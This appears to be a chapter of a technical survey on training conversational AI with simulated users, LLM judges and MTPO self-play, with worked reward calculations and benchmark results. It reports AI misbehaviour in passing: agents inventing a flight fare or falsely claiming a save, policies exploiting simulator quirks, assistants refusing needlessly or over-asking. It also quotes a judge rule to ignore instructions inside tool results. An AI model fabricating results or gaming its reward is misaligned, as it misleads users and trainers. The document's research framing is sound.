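*CollabLLM* is worth going through in detail, because it used a prompted simulator and did improve people's experience. For each candidate reply, the program simulates up to two further turns, and does so three times. It scores the resulting conversations, and *CollabLLM* takes the average as the reward for that reply. The score is

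score = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success compares the result with a reference: similarity to an original article for documents, passing tests for code, and a correct answer for mathematics. The middle term penalises long conversations, and the last is a judge's rating of engagement from 0 to 1. Because only the last term comes from a judge, the reward is still partly hand-crafted.

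For code, λ is 0.0005. If a simulated conversation has 800 tokens, the program passes its tests and the judge gives 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.3. If a second simulated conversation also scores 1.3, and a third fails its tests and scores 0.2, the reply's reward is the average of the three scores, about 0.93.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately and adds steps the user never asked for, like removing punctuation. The alternative reply asks which options the user wants. A helpfulness judge that sees only the two replies prefers the code. A correctness test gives both zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. After two more simulated turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to a working program.

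The trainers first produced a fixed dataset of conversations between GPT-4o as the assistant and GPT-4o mini as the user. At each turn they ranked several replies by their rewards, saved a better and a worse one as a training pair, and continued the conversation from the better one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO. In a further online stage, the Llama model wrote the replies itself. The table shows results with the simulated user.

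| Model | Similarity to the target document | Code that passes (%) | Correct mathematics answers (%) | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Llama prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| DPO continued online | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

Interactivity, which a judge model rated and the training reward included, improved by far the most. Performance on the tasks also improved, but by less.

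In the test with people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document over at least eight turns with the original, prompted or trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, *CollabLLM*, and people took 10.4% less time than with the original. About 57% of people using the trained model rated the quality of their document 9 to 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those using the original. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the trained model asked for information it already had.

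In a separate test, the trained model also asked somewhat too many questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a short story, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. A simulated user will answer needless questions without complaint, and the penalty on length may not be enough to discourage them.

Several differences between the two projects may explain why people noticed an improvement here but not in Suh and colleagues' study with a prompted user. *CollabLLM* started from a larger model and anchored its score to reference answers, which a policy can't satisfy just by pleasing a judge. Its participants also rated one assistant each, instead of comparing replies side by side. No experiment has separated these explanations. *CollabLLM* also didn't try a different simulator, so its results don't show that the prompted one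 was good enough, and a fine-tuned one might have done better.

### Attempts from the current policy, and different ones

The online stage in *CollabLLM* used on-policy data, meaning conversations produced by the current policy. In the fixed dataset, GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side, so Llama's training suffered from covariate shift. Going online seems to have helped, judging by the table, but the online model also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. Gao and colleagues' experiment with fixed and self-generated histories, described earlier, is better evidence.

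The simulator has a similar problem. Suh and colleagues point out that they fine-tuned their simulated user on conversations between people and older OpenAI models. As the policy changes, it may lead conversations into situations those logs don't cover, where the simulator may behave strangely and the policy may learn to exploit this. They suggest periodically collecting new conversations with people, or starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns.

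Attempts at the same task also have to differ, because a judge cannot prefer one of several identical attempts and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Trainers therefore sample with some randomness and run each task more than twice. Chen et al. and Gul et al. both used eight attempts per starting point when they trained their simulators.

But variety isn't useful when it only reflects luck with the user, and that luck can be large. In Dou and colleagues' data, 34 pairs of people had worked on the same mathematics problem with the same AI tutor, and in 35% of the pairs one person got the right answer and the other didn't. Giving the user the same persona and goal in every attempt at a task removes some of this luck, and different personas on different tasks can still supply a wide range of users.

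### Tools instead of users, and what it all costs

Tools are easier to work with than simulated users, since most programs give the same output for the same input. Before each new attempt, the trainer has to restore any files or databases that the previous one changed. Live services are less repeatable because search results and prices change. *ToolTurns* handles this by replaying saved responses where it has them and using a language model to generate plausible ones where it doesn't. The generated responses bring back some of the uncertainty of a simulated user.

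Many tasks need both tools and a simulated user, and the user tends to be the less reliable of the two. Gholami and colleagues added a checker that looks for eleven kinds of fault in each simulated message, such as claiming that the assistant said something it didn't, and a fixer that rewrites faulty messages. In a blind test on 120 rewritten messages, people preferred the new version 63% of the time. This adds at least one model call for every message.

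Simulated users still cost far less than people. In *SimulatorArena*, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a profiled simulator. At those prices, eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $43,000 with people and $720 with the simulator. The human conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, so 8,000 of them would take over 2,600 hours of people's time, and the trainer would need new conversations every time the policy changed.

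*CollabLLM* simulates three futures of up to two turns each for every candidate reply, so each reply needs up to six extra turns. With two candidates at each of five turns, that is up to 60 extra turns, while two complete five-turn conversations need only ten turns.

Using a separate judge to rate conversations requires more computation. Naous and colleagues avoided this by training a simulator that privately rates the assistant from 1 to 5 before writing each message. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained with external judges, with less than half the computation. But because one model supplies both the conversation and the ratings, an error in how it represents users' preferences would affect both.

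## How a judge model evaluates a whole trajectory

A judge's prompt contains the task, the rubric, the transcript of one or more trajectories, and instructions for wording the verdict. The judge replies with the verdict and often a short explanation, and the training program turns the verdict into a number.

### From transcript to number

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and use software tools, and published its judge's full prompt. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads the user's request, a numbered list of tool calls with their results, and the final answer, but not the policy's reasoning. The prompt tells the judge to treat all this material as data and never follow instructions inside it, since instructions in a tool result could otherwise determine the verdict.

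The rubric has three criteria:

- Quality: the answer correctly provides everything the user asked for.
- Faithfulness: the tool results support whatever the answer presents as coming from the tools.
- Utility: the tools returned enough evidence for the task, whether or not the answer used it.

For each criterion, the judge counts the relevant items and answers YES if all of them pass, PARTIAL if at least half do, and NO otherwise. The training program then treats PARTIAL as NO and looks up the reward for the combination of verdicts in a table.

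Suppose a user wants tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon and the cheapest flight there from Madrid. The forecast tool works in all three attempts, but the first flight search returns an error. Under Yue and colleagues' rules, the attempts would receive these rewards:

| What the assistant does next | Quality | Faithfulness | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the forecast and admits that the flight search failed | PARTIAL | YES | PARTIAL | −0.5 |
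| Gives the forecast and invents a fare | PARTIAL | PARTIAL | PARTIAL | −0.5 |
| Searches again and correctly reports both | YES | YES | YES | 1.5 |

The judge detects the invented fare, but converting its verdict to a number discards that information, so the honest failure and the dishonest one get the same reward. Yue and colleagues' table lists an honest report of failed tools as an example of a −0.5 answer, perhaps to discourage the policy from giving up. When the tools return enough evidence, honesty does raise the reward, since an incomplete but faithful answer gets 0.5 and an unfaithful one gets 0. A judge that compared the first two attempts directly could prefer the honest one.

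To check the judge, Yue and colleagues labelled 100 trajectories by hand. The judge agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. They call this reliable, which seems a little generous because the reward depends on all three verdicts. All three can be right in at most 81% of trajectories, and in only about 60% if the errors are independent, though the reward can still be right when some verdicts are wrong.

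Leaving out the policy's reasoning may not reduce the judge's accuracy much. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on attempts at phone tasks. When judges had three screenshots of each attempt, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and made no difference to a Qwen model's. The reasoning also contains the policy's own account of how well it did, which a judge may believe too readily.

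### Scoring one, comparing two or ranking several

A judge can score each trajectory alone, compare two, or rank a whole group, which researchers call pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. A pairwise verdict becomes a number when the program counts a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and averages over an attempt's comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two ways to choose the pairs. The program can compare every attempt with every other, or compare them all with a single attempt called the pivot. In both cases the judge reads each pair in both orders. With eight attempts at a task, the costs are as follows:

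| Method | Judge calls | Transcripts to read | What the trainer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each attempt alone | 8 | 8 | How good each attempt is on a fixed scale |
| Compare each attempt with the pivot | 14 | 28 | Which attempts beat the pivot |
| Compare every pair | 56 | 112 | How often each attempt beats the others |
| Rank all eight at once | 1 | 8 | A complete order, which implies 28 pairwise choices |

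Unlike a comparison, a score can show that all eight attempts at a task were bad, and a trainer can compare it with scores on other tasks. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* therefore recommends scores when each output needs its own rating, and comparisons when relative quality matters more. GRPO is closer to the second case because it uses only relative scores.

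Comparisons also seem to be more accurate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that language-model judges were right 7 to 10 percentage points more often when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each separately, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. Yu studied simulated control problems, not conversations, but *EvoRS* (2026) similarly describes pairwise judging as often more stable when two answers to the same prompt differ only subtly. A judge that reads one transcript at a time has to apply the same standard in every call, and its scores tend to bunch together.

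Ranking eight transcripts of 5,000 tokens each in a single call takes a 40,000-token prompt, and if the judge misreads one attempt, it can rank that attempt wrongly against several others. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models judge more reliably when they assess several items together, and applies this approach to finding the first mistake in each of several solutions. But the method sometimes gave an inflated score to the hypothesis that every solution went wrong at the same step, regardless of where the mistakes were.

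### Judging during training or beforehand

Yue and colleagues called their judge during training, which made two passes over 16,384 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass. That produced about 262,000 trajectories. Some of these trajectories didn't need the judge, because a program could check the answer or there was no answer to check.

Comparing every pair in both orders would have taken about 1.8 million calls. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing two conversations cost $0.0023 with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and more than ten times as much with the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, 1.8 million comparisons would cost about $4,200 with Gemma and over $42,000 with Gemini, and longer transcripts would cost more. Judging also delays training, since the policy can't update until the verdicts arrive, although many calls can run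 in parallel.

The alternative is to collect the judge's labels first and use them to train a smaller reward model or preference model. Labelling 20,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $92 with Gemma. The smaller model then outputs only a number, whereas Gemini generated an average of 1,723 tokens per comparison.

The trainer gives up some flexibility in exchange. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a reward model usually gives no written explanation and that its criteria come from its training data. If the rubric omits honesty, a trainer can correct a prompted judge by adding a sentence, but correcting a reward model requires new labels. The smaller model also adds its own mistakes to the judge's. If the judge is right 85% of the time and the smaller model reproduces its labels 90% of the time, with independent errors, the smaller model is right only 78% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15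 × 0.10).

Labels collected beforehand become less useful as the policy changes. For example, if the first labeled trajectories come from a teacher model that often refuses to hold discussions, the preference model mainly learns that refusing is bad. After some training, the teacher never refuses, and its lessons differ in how well it runs the discussion. The preference model was trained on few pairs that show this difference. The usual remedy is to periodically sample new trajectories from the current policy, have the judge label them, and continue training the preference model on them.

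A prompted judge doesn't rely on old labels that can become outdated, but the pairs it compares also change during training. Yu trained policies with a language model as the judge and found that its accuracy was close to chance on pairs of nearly tied failures, which dominate early in training. Attempts may become hard to tell apart again later, once most of them are good.

Yu also tested whether a reward model has benefits other than lower cost, by giving the same comparisons to two methods, one that used them directly and one that first fitted a reward model. The reward model did not improve results, and it made them worse when a sum of scores for single steps explained the comparisons poorly. At least in Yu's control problems, then, the main reasons to use a smaller model are price and speed.

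### Random error and consistent bias

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can be useful, if the mistakes are random. Suppose people would prefer the lesson with a discussion to the lecture in 70% of pairs, and the judge picks the right lesson 85% of the time. It chooses the discussion when it is right about one of the 70% or wrong about one of the other 30%:

0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64

The discussion still wins, but its win rate is now 14 points above 50% instead of 20. A smaller lead takes more data to detect. The trainer needs about 21 comparisons with a perfect judge, and about 47 with this one, for the observed win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

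Yu proves a general version of this result. If a judge reverses each label with probability ε, the expected update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. With ε = 0.15, the factor is 0.7, so a 20-point lead becomes 14 points. The noise in each label doesn't shrink, so the signal gets weaker relative to it.

When Yu reversed 25% of the labels at random, which halves the expected update, training collapsed. The same share of errors did little damage when most of them fell on pairs of nearly equal trajectories, where choosing the wrong one matters less. This is somewhat reassuring, because real judges probably make most of their mistakes on such pairs.

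Consistent errors are worse than random ones, because they can change what the policy learns. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two conversations 60% of the time. A judge with 85% accuracy and random errors prefers the shorter one in 57% of pairs, so training favours short conversations, as it should. A second judge has the same accuracy, but all its errors favour the longer conversation. It prefers the shorter one in only 60% − 15% = 45% of pairs, so training makes the policy wordier. Collecting more labels from this judge only reinforces the bias. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would score the two judges equally.

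The order in which a judge sees two conversations can bias its choice, but a trainer can turn most of this bias into random error by shuffling the order. Suppose a judge picks the first conversation regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and judges the rest correctly. If two behaviours are equally good but one always comes first, that one wins 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% of the time. Shuffling brings this back to 50%. Yu proves that a preference for the first position doesn't change the expected update as long as the order doesn't depend on what the policy did, though it does add noise.

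Judging the two conversations in both orders removes more of the noise than judging them in one random order. If the verdict changes when the conversations swap places, the two results average out to a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, so some researchers use one random order instead, as *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does when it measures judges' accuracy.

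Swapping the order doesn't correct a judge's bias about length, because the longer conversation is still longer in second place. Wang and colleagues list a preference for wordy text among the known biases of judges. With agents, a judge could also look accurate just by favouring short attempts, because successful attempts at computer tasks usually took fewer steps than failed ones, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AJ-Bench*. They deliberately picked long successes and short failures for their test. A trainer can similarly check the judge on pairs where the better trajectory is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. Subtracting a penalty for length, as *CollabLLM* does, counteracts a preference for long text but would make a preference for short text worse.

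### How often judges are right about phone tasks

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 attempts by four AI agents at 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students watched each attempt, marked it as a success or a failure, and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, two annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. About 53% of the attempts were successes.

The researchers combined six ways of prompting a judge with five language models to get 30 judges. Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the best matched the settled labels about as often as two annotators matched each other. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

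The most accurate judge used a simple prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote for comparison. The prompt contains the actions in order and up to 48 screenshots, with instructions to judge the outcome rather than the route, accept a success that came before the last step, and ignore mistakes that the agent corrected. The judge outputs 1 or 0, its confidence and a brief reason. With three of the five models, this prompt beat all the methods from earlier benchmarks, and with the other two it came within 1.2 points of the best.

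Giving the judge more screenshots doesn't always help. At about the same cost, a GPT-5 mini judge was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

To study the worst errors, Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of the five older methods misjudged. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 such attempts were successes that the judges rejected. The most common cause was relying too much on the last screenshot and missing that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted. Often the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park. The same prompts can therefore produce a strict judge with one model and a lenient judge with another.

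An error about one attempt doesn't necessarily reverse a preference. If a judge is right about 90% of attempts and its errors are independent, it ranks a success above a failure 81% of the time, gives them the same mark 18% of the time, and reverses them 1% of the time. But when both attempts succeed, it wrongly prefers one of them 18% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO four times, changing only the source of the reward. In one run, the reward came from hand-written programs that inspect the phone's state. In the other three, it came from the simple judge, using a different model each time. They then scored all four trained agents with the hand-written programs.

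| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels (%) | Success on easy tasks (%) | Success on all 116 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| Judge using GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| Judge using GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Judge using Qwen | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 |

The order is as hoped, but it is weak evidence because each reward was used in only one training run. The first agent also had an advantage because the same programs were used to train and test it, which probably explains some of its nine-point lead on the easy tasks.

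The last two judges were equally accurate but made different errors. When the GPT-5.2 judge labelled an attempt a success, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues suspect that accepting failures does more harm in training than rejecting successes, since it directly rewards bad behaviour. That is plausible, but the table uses the best saved version of each agent, and at the end of training the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks.

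### Letting the judge inspect the environment

Even a careful judge can make errors when the transcript doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state of a computer, including its files, databases and network connections, from what a screenshot shows. An agent may report that it saved a document when the save failed, and the transcript might look the same as that of a successful save.

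Shi and colleagues tested whether giving the judge tools helps. Their benchmark, *AJ-Bench*, has 516 agent attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replays the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state of the computer. The judge can then open the files, query the database or look at the screen before it decides. For search tasks, the judge can search the web.

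The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of approved attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge approved. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The scores without tools are poor, since a judge that approved everything would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

The benefit of tools depended on the task. They raised GPT-5 mini's score by 31 points on presentations but by less than 2 on one kind of database. A better model can partly make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the transcript alone, more than GPT-5 mini did with tools. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised the scores, but longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high.

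Inspection makes each verdict slower and more expensive, and the trainer has to keep or rebuild the final state of every attempt. It also works only for facts that the judge can look up, which rules out questions such as whether a student will remember the lesson next week.

### Finding one bad turn in a conversation

MobileJudgeBench and *AJ-Bench* test judges on one attempt at a time. Tang and colleagues tested comparisons between whole conversations, which is closer to what preference training requires. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation, the assistant made one mistake in one turn, such as refusing to answer an answerable question or contradicting something it had said earlier. In the other, the assistant faced similar pressure and handled it well.

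The judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and got credit only if all three were right. This is stricter than training requires, but it rules out lucky guesses. The researchers generated 1,200 pairs and kept 652 after running automatic checks and removing pairs that were uninformative or probably mislabelled.

They rated 21 judges and all the pairs on one scale, like chess players, where a judge "beats" a pair by answering it correctly. The ratings imply these chances of a fully correct answer on a typical pair:

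| Judge | Rating | Assistant refuses needlessly | Assistant fails to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | over 99% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1505 | 98% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Failing to ask for clarification was the hardest flaw to identify. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a judge's preferences to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions, such as which Cambridge the user means. Labeling errors may partly explain the difficulty, since 11 of the 17 pairs that the researchers removed after checking a sample by hand involved this flaw.

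The researchers also had the judges score each conversation in a sample of 100 pairs on its own, from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini scored the better conversation over four points higher than the worse one, while the three weakest judges scored it less than one point higher. Avoiding separate scores therefore matters more when the judge is weak.

Judges also did better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the original pairs but seventh on pairs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. This effect could matter in training if the judge and the policy come from the same model family, and using a judge from a different family is a simple precaution.

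Once the judge's instructions are reasonable, changing the model seems to help more than elaborating the prompt. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 in four ways, including adding hints about the types of flaw and asking it to reason step by step. None of these changes made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 with the ordinary prompt. This may also be why Wang and colleagues' simple prompt did well.

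## Training against a preference model through self-play

A judge compares two attempts, but most training methods first turn that comparison into a score for each attempt. Shani et al. designed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) to work without these scores. The policy completes two conversations from the same prompt, a preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first, and the policy learns from these comparisons between its own conversations.

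### When no score fits the preferences

Suppose a judge rates lessons on three criteria and prefers whichever lesson is better on at least two of them. Three lessons rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Enthusiasm | B | C | A |
| Participation | C | A | B |

A rater who prefers whichever lesson is better on at least two of three criteria will choose lesson A over B for clarity and participation, B over C for clarity and enthusiasm, and C over A for enthusiasm and participation. No reward model can reproduce these choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives this two-out-of-three rule as one source of cycles and voting as another. If the rows of the table are three people's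 rankings, each person is consistent, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. It also proves that, with at least three labellers whose rankings follow a standard random model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. This may matter less for reward models in practice, because one cycle among thousands of possible responses does little harm if it involves only responses that nobody would want.

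The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If lesson A beats lesson B 73% of the time and B beats lesson C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time. A judge who prefers A to C only 75% of the time still ranks the lessons consistently, but no scores reproduce all three percentages.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language-model judges produce cycles when comparing single replies from three models, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Position bias caused some of these cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed no cycles among 20 models when averaged over all instructions.

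So cycles seem fairly uncommon with a decent judge, and both of these judges are old. But GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest when the three models were about equally good. Attempts by a single policy are also likely to be close in quality, so cycles may be more common in training than in a comparison of very different models.

### A policy that no other policy beats

If no score exists to maximise, training needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed one for single replies, and MTPO extends it to conversations. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by policy π to one by policy π′, averaged over prompts and everything the policies and users might write. The goal is

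π* = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

π* is the policy that does best against its toughest rival. It comes from a two-player game in which the players' chances of winning add up to 1. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since π* wins half the time against itself, it must win at least half the time against every other policy.

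A teacher who always gives lesson A loses every comparison with a teacher who always gives lesson C. A teacher who picks one of the three lessons at random wins half the comparisons with any other teacher, however that teacher chooses among them. Random choice is therefore the equilibrium. If one lesson beat both others, the equilibrium would be to give that lesson every time.

Liu and colleagues proved this more generally. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy mixes several responses exactly when no single response wins a majority against every other. They consider this an advantage, because responses that a minority prefers keep some probability, while a policy that fully maximises a reward model's score tends to settle on one response. Mixing seems more useful for questions of opinion than for tutoring, where a student presumably wants a good lesson rather than one chosen at random.

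MTPO adds the KL penalty to the game, and both players pay it:

P_α(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − α · KL(π, π_ref) + α · KL(π′, π_ref)

The weight α has the same role as β in the earlier formulas, and the KL terms cover whole conversations. Lang and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Earlier work had also pursued this goal for trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to theoretical work by Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) pursued a similar goal on continuous control tasks. MTPO applied the idea to language models in conversation.

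### The value of a single message

The game has a result only at the end, but an update has to change the probabilities of individual messages. Reinforcement learning usually connects the two with a Q-function, which gives the expected result of taking a certain action now and following the policy afterwards. MTPO's Q-function measures the result against a rival:

Q(x_h, y_h) = average of [ P(x_{H+1} beats π′) − α · (sum of KL(π, π_ref) at states x_h to x_H) ]

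The average is over all the ways a conversation in state x_h could continue after message y_h, with policy π writing the remaining messages. The first term is the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one by the rival π′. The second is the penalty for departing from the reference policy on the remaining turns. If the penalty is negligible, a Q-value of 0.6 means that conversations continuing from x_h with y_h are preferred to the rival's 60% of the time.

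The policy continues from state x_h, but the rival starts again from the opening prompt, so it isn't affected by any mistakes made before x_h. This disadvantage is intentional, because the policy is supposed to beat every other policy, including those that would never have reached x_h.

Suppose a teacher opens with a lecture that bores the student, and the teacher's best recovery is to apologise and switch to a discussion. This recovery might beat other ways of continuing the same lesson 80% of the time, but beat the rival's complete lessons only 30% of the time. If the rival also had to continue with the bored student, the recovery would get a value of 0.8, which would not reflect the poor opening. Against a rival that starts afresh, it gets 0.3. Apart from the penalty, a message's Q-value is the average value of the states it leads to, so the lower value also reduces the Q-value of the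 opening lecture.

Lang and colleagues prove that this Q-function can be used to train the policy one state at a time. When two policies play the same opponent, the difference between their results equals a sum of differences at individual states. Choosing better messages in each state, after accounting for the KL penalty, therefore improves the policy's result over whole conversations.

### One update, worked through

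MTPO uses the current policy as its own rival, which is called self-play. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(αη) × π_t(y | x)^(1−αη) × exp(η · Q(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, and η is the learning rate. The first factor pulls the policy towards the reference policy, the second keeps it close to the current policy, and the third favours messages that lead to wins.

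Suppose the student has just asked for a class discussion, and the teacher can agree or keep lecturing. Let α be 0.1 and η be 2, so αη is 0.2.

| | Keep lecturing | Start a discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Current policy | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Q-value | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Reference policy to the power 0.2 | 0.956 | 0.725 |
| Current policy to the power 0.8 | 0.665 | 0.480 |
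| exp(2 × Q-value) | 2.226 | 3.669 |
| Product of the last three rows | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| New policy | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The update raises the probability of a discussion from 40% to 47%. Without the pull towards the reference policy, the same Q-values would have raised it to 52%. Repeated updates would eventually bring it to about 75% if the Q-values stayed fixed, but they change because the rival is learning too. Once the rival also starts discussions, starting one no longer gives the same advantage.

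### What the theorem guarantees

Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the learning rate shrinks according to η = 2 / (α(t + 2)). After t updates,

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ 32 · H · B² / (α² · (t + 1))

where the KL divergence is over whole conversations, H is the number of turns, and B is a bound on the size of the Q-values. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the limit. The guarantee covers the latest policy, which is convenient because that is the one a developer would want to use. For Direct Nash Optimization, a single-turn method that Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the corresponding guarantee covers only an even mixture of all the policies produced along the way.

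The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The trainer knows the exact Q-value of every message in every state, which in general requires knowing how users will respond and how the judge will choose.
- The policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, so that changing one entry leaves the others alone.
- Conversations have a fixed maximum length.
- The probabilities of preferring the first conversation and preferring the second add up to 1, whichever order the judge sees them in.

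A language model doesn't satisfy the first two. The bound is also discouraging if taken literally. With ten turns, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the theorem guarantees a KL divergence below 1 only after about 32,000 exact updates. With α = 0.01, a value Lang and colleagues tried, it requires 3.2 million, while their training runs lasted 50,000 approximate steps. The theorem is a good reason to expect the method to move in the right direction, but it doesn't show that a particular run converged.

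### The version for language models

In place of exact Q-values, the practical version uses an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts how well a conversation will turn out from its current state. One round has four steps:

1. The policy completes two conversations with the simulated student from the same prompt.
2. The preference model reads both and outputs the probability that the first is better.
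3. The program uses this result and the critic's predictions to estimate an advantage for each of the teacher's messages.
4. An update makes messages with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, applies the KL penalty, and corrects the critic's predictions.

The critic makes one prediction per turn rather than one per token, because the theory treats a whole message as a single action. It trains for 1,000 steps before the policy starts to learn, presumably so that the policy doesn't learn from the critic's first, nearly random predictions.

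Lang and colleagues also dropped the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. They argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy already keeps training stable, though they expect that restoring the term would help. They also approximate the rival, using a single conversation to represent everything the current policy might have written.

The preference model is trained on a judge's labels before self-play and then stays fixed. Self-play keeps the opponent up to date, but the labels still go out of date as the lessons change. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the preferences are known. Tsai and colleagues point out that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization "does not inherit these guarantees", and the same applies to MTPO with neural networks.

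A variant called MTPO-τ plays the game with a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, formed by raising each policy's probabilities to a power and multiplying them. It did better than plain MTPO in the tutoring experiment, even though the best setting gave the reference policy a weight of only 0.0375. Lang and colleagues suspect that a policy becomes too predictable during training, so its two conversations are nearly the same and comparing them provides little training signal. The blend adds some variety but requires running the reference policy while generating the conversations.

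### The same optimiser with a fixed reward model

To test whether self-play helps, Lang and colleagues built multi-turn RLHF, a method that also judges whole conversations but uses scores. It trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on labelled pairs of conversations, then uses that model's score r(x_{H+1}) in the Q-function in place of MTPO's P(x_{H+1} beats π′). The rest of the optimiser is the same, and a corresponding theorem guarantees that the method converges to the policy that maximises the model's reward minus the KL penalty.

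A score rates a conversation on its own, so it stays the same however good the policy becomes. It also depends on which conversations happened to be in the labelled data. Suppose the data for the three lessons in the cycle contain 80 comparisons of A with B, 10 of B with C, and 10 of C with A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of about 2.3, C about 1.1 and B zero. It predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, although C always beats A. A's 80 wins over B outweigh its 10 losses to C, so multi-turn RLHF would train the teacher to give lesson A.

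A preference model can store the three results separately. If the policy starts to choose lesson A more often, A becomes the usual opponent in self-play, and C then gets the highest Q-value. The shrinking steps and the KL penalty stop the policy from cycling through the lessons forever.

If the preferences fit a single score, a higher score makes a conversation more likely to be preferred to any other conversation. The two methods then rank conversations in the same order and differ only in how strongly they reward each improvement. If MTPO still did better, the cause would have to be something other than cycles in the preferences, such as a more accurate preference model.
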